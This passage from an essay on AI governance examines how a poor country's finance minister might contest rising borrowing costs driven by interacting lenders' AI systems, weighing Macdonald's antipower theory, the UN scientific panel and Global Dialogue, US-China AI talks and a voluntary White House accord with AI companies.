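Macdonald also acknowledges that antipower develops unevenly. It tends to be strongest among people who already have money, contacts and organisations, and the teachers in a poor country may have few of these. A rich country's pension savers might persuade their regulator to investigate a lender long before the teachers could. Cultivating existing antipower may therefore help the people who need it least, unless someone deliberately supports those with fewer resources. A fund that paid for small countries' auditors and lawyers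 would be a good start.

Macdonald's theory is also limited to power that groups exercise as agents. The second point on the interest rate came from how the systems interacted, and no group agent was responsible for it. Her overlapping bodies can reduce it only by regulating each lender's system separately, as in the example. This works if someone understands how the systems affect one another. On the electricity grid where countries' AI agents trade unpredictably, it would be much harder to know what to require of each agent.

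### What existing bodies can compel

The minister could try taking her complaint to one of two AI bodies that the United Nations General Assembly created in August 2025, an independent scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report, which is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can order a lender or an AI developer to do anything. In February 2026, the United States, where many of the largest developers are based, voted against appointing the panel's members.

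The panel could still help her by studying borrowing costs in many countries and showing that lenders' systems react to one another, which she could hardly prove from her own country's loans. She could then present this evidence to the lenders' home governments at the Dialogue. They would not have to reply, but they would find it harder to deny that there was a problem.

The dialogue between the United States and China leaves her country out. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced regular talks on advanced AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, Axios and Reuters reported. Such a channel might prevent a malfunction from starting a war, as happens in Critch's story about two automated defence systems, and that would benefit everyone. But if the two governments then agreed on rules for advanced AI, other countries might have to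 live with rules they had no part in making. They would also lose some of the protection they now get from turning to one power when the other makes demands.

President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. These could do some good, because an auditor may find problems that managers would rather not look for. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it morally binding. A company that falsely claimed to have had an audit might break American consumer law, but one that openly withdrew from the accord would probably face only embarrassment.

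Even a strictly enforced accord would do little for the minister. It applies to companies that develop AI systems and make chips, whereas her complaint is about lenders that use such systems. The European Commission can at least order developers to change their models, but her country has no vote on those orders.
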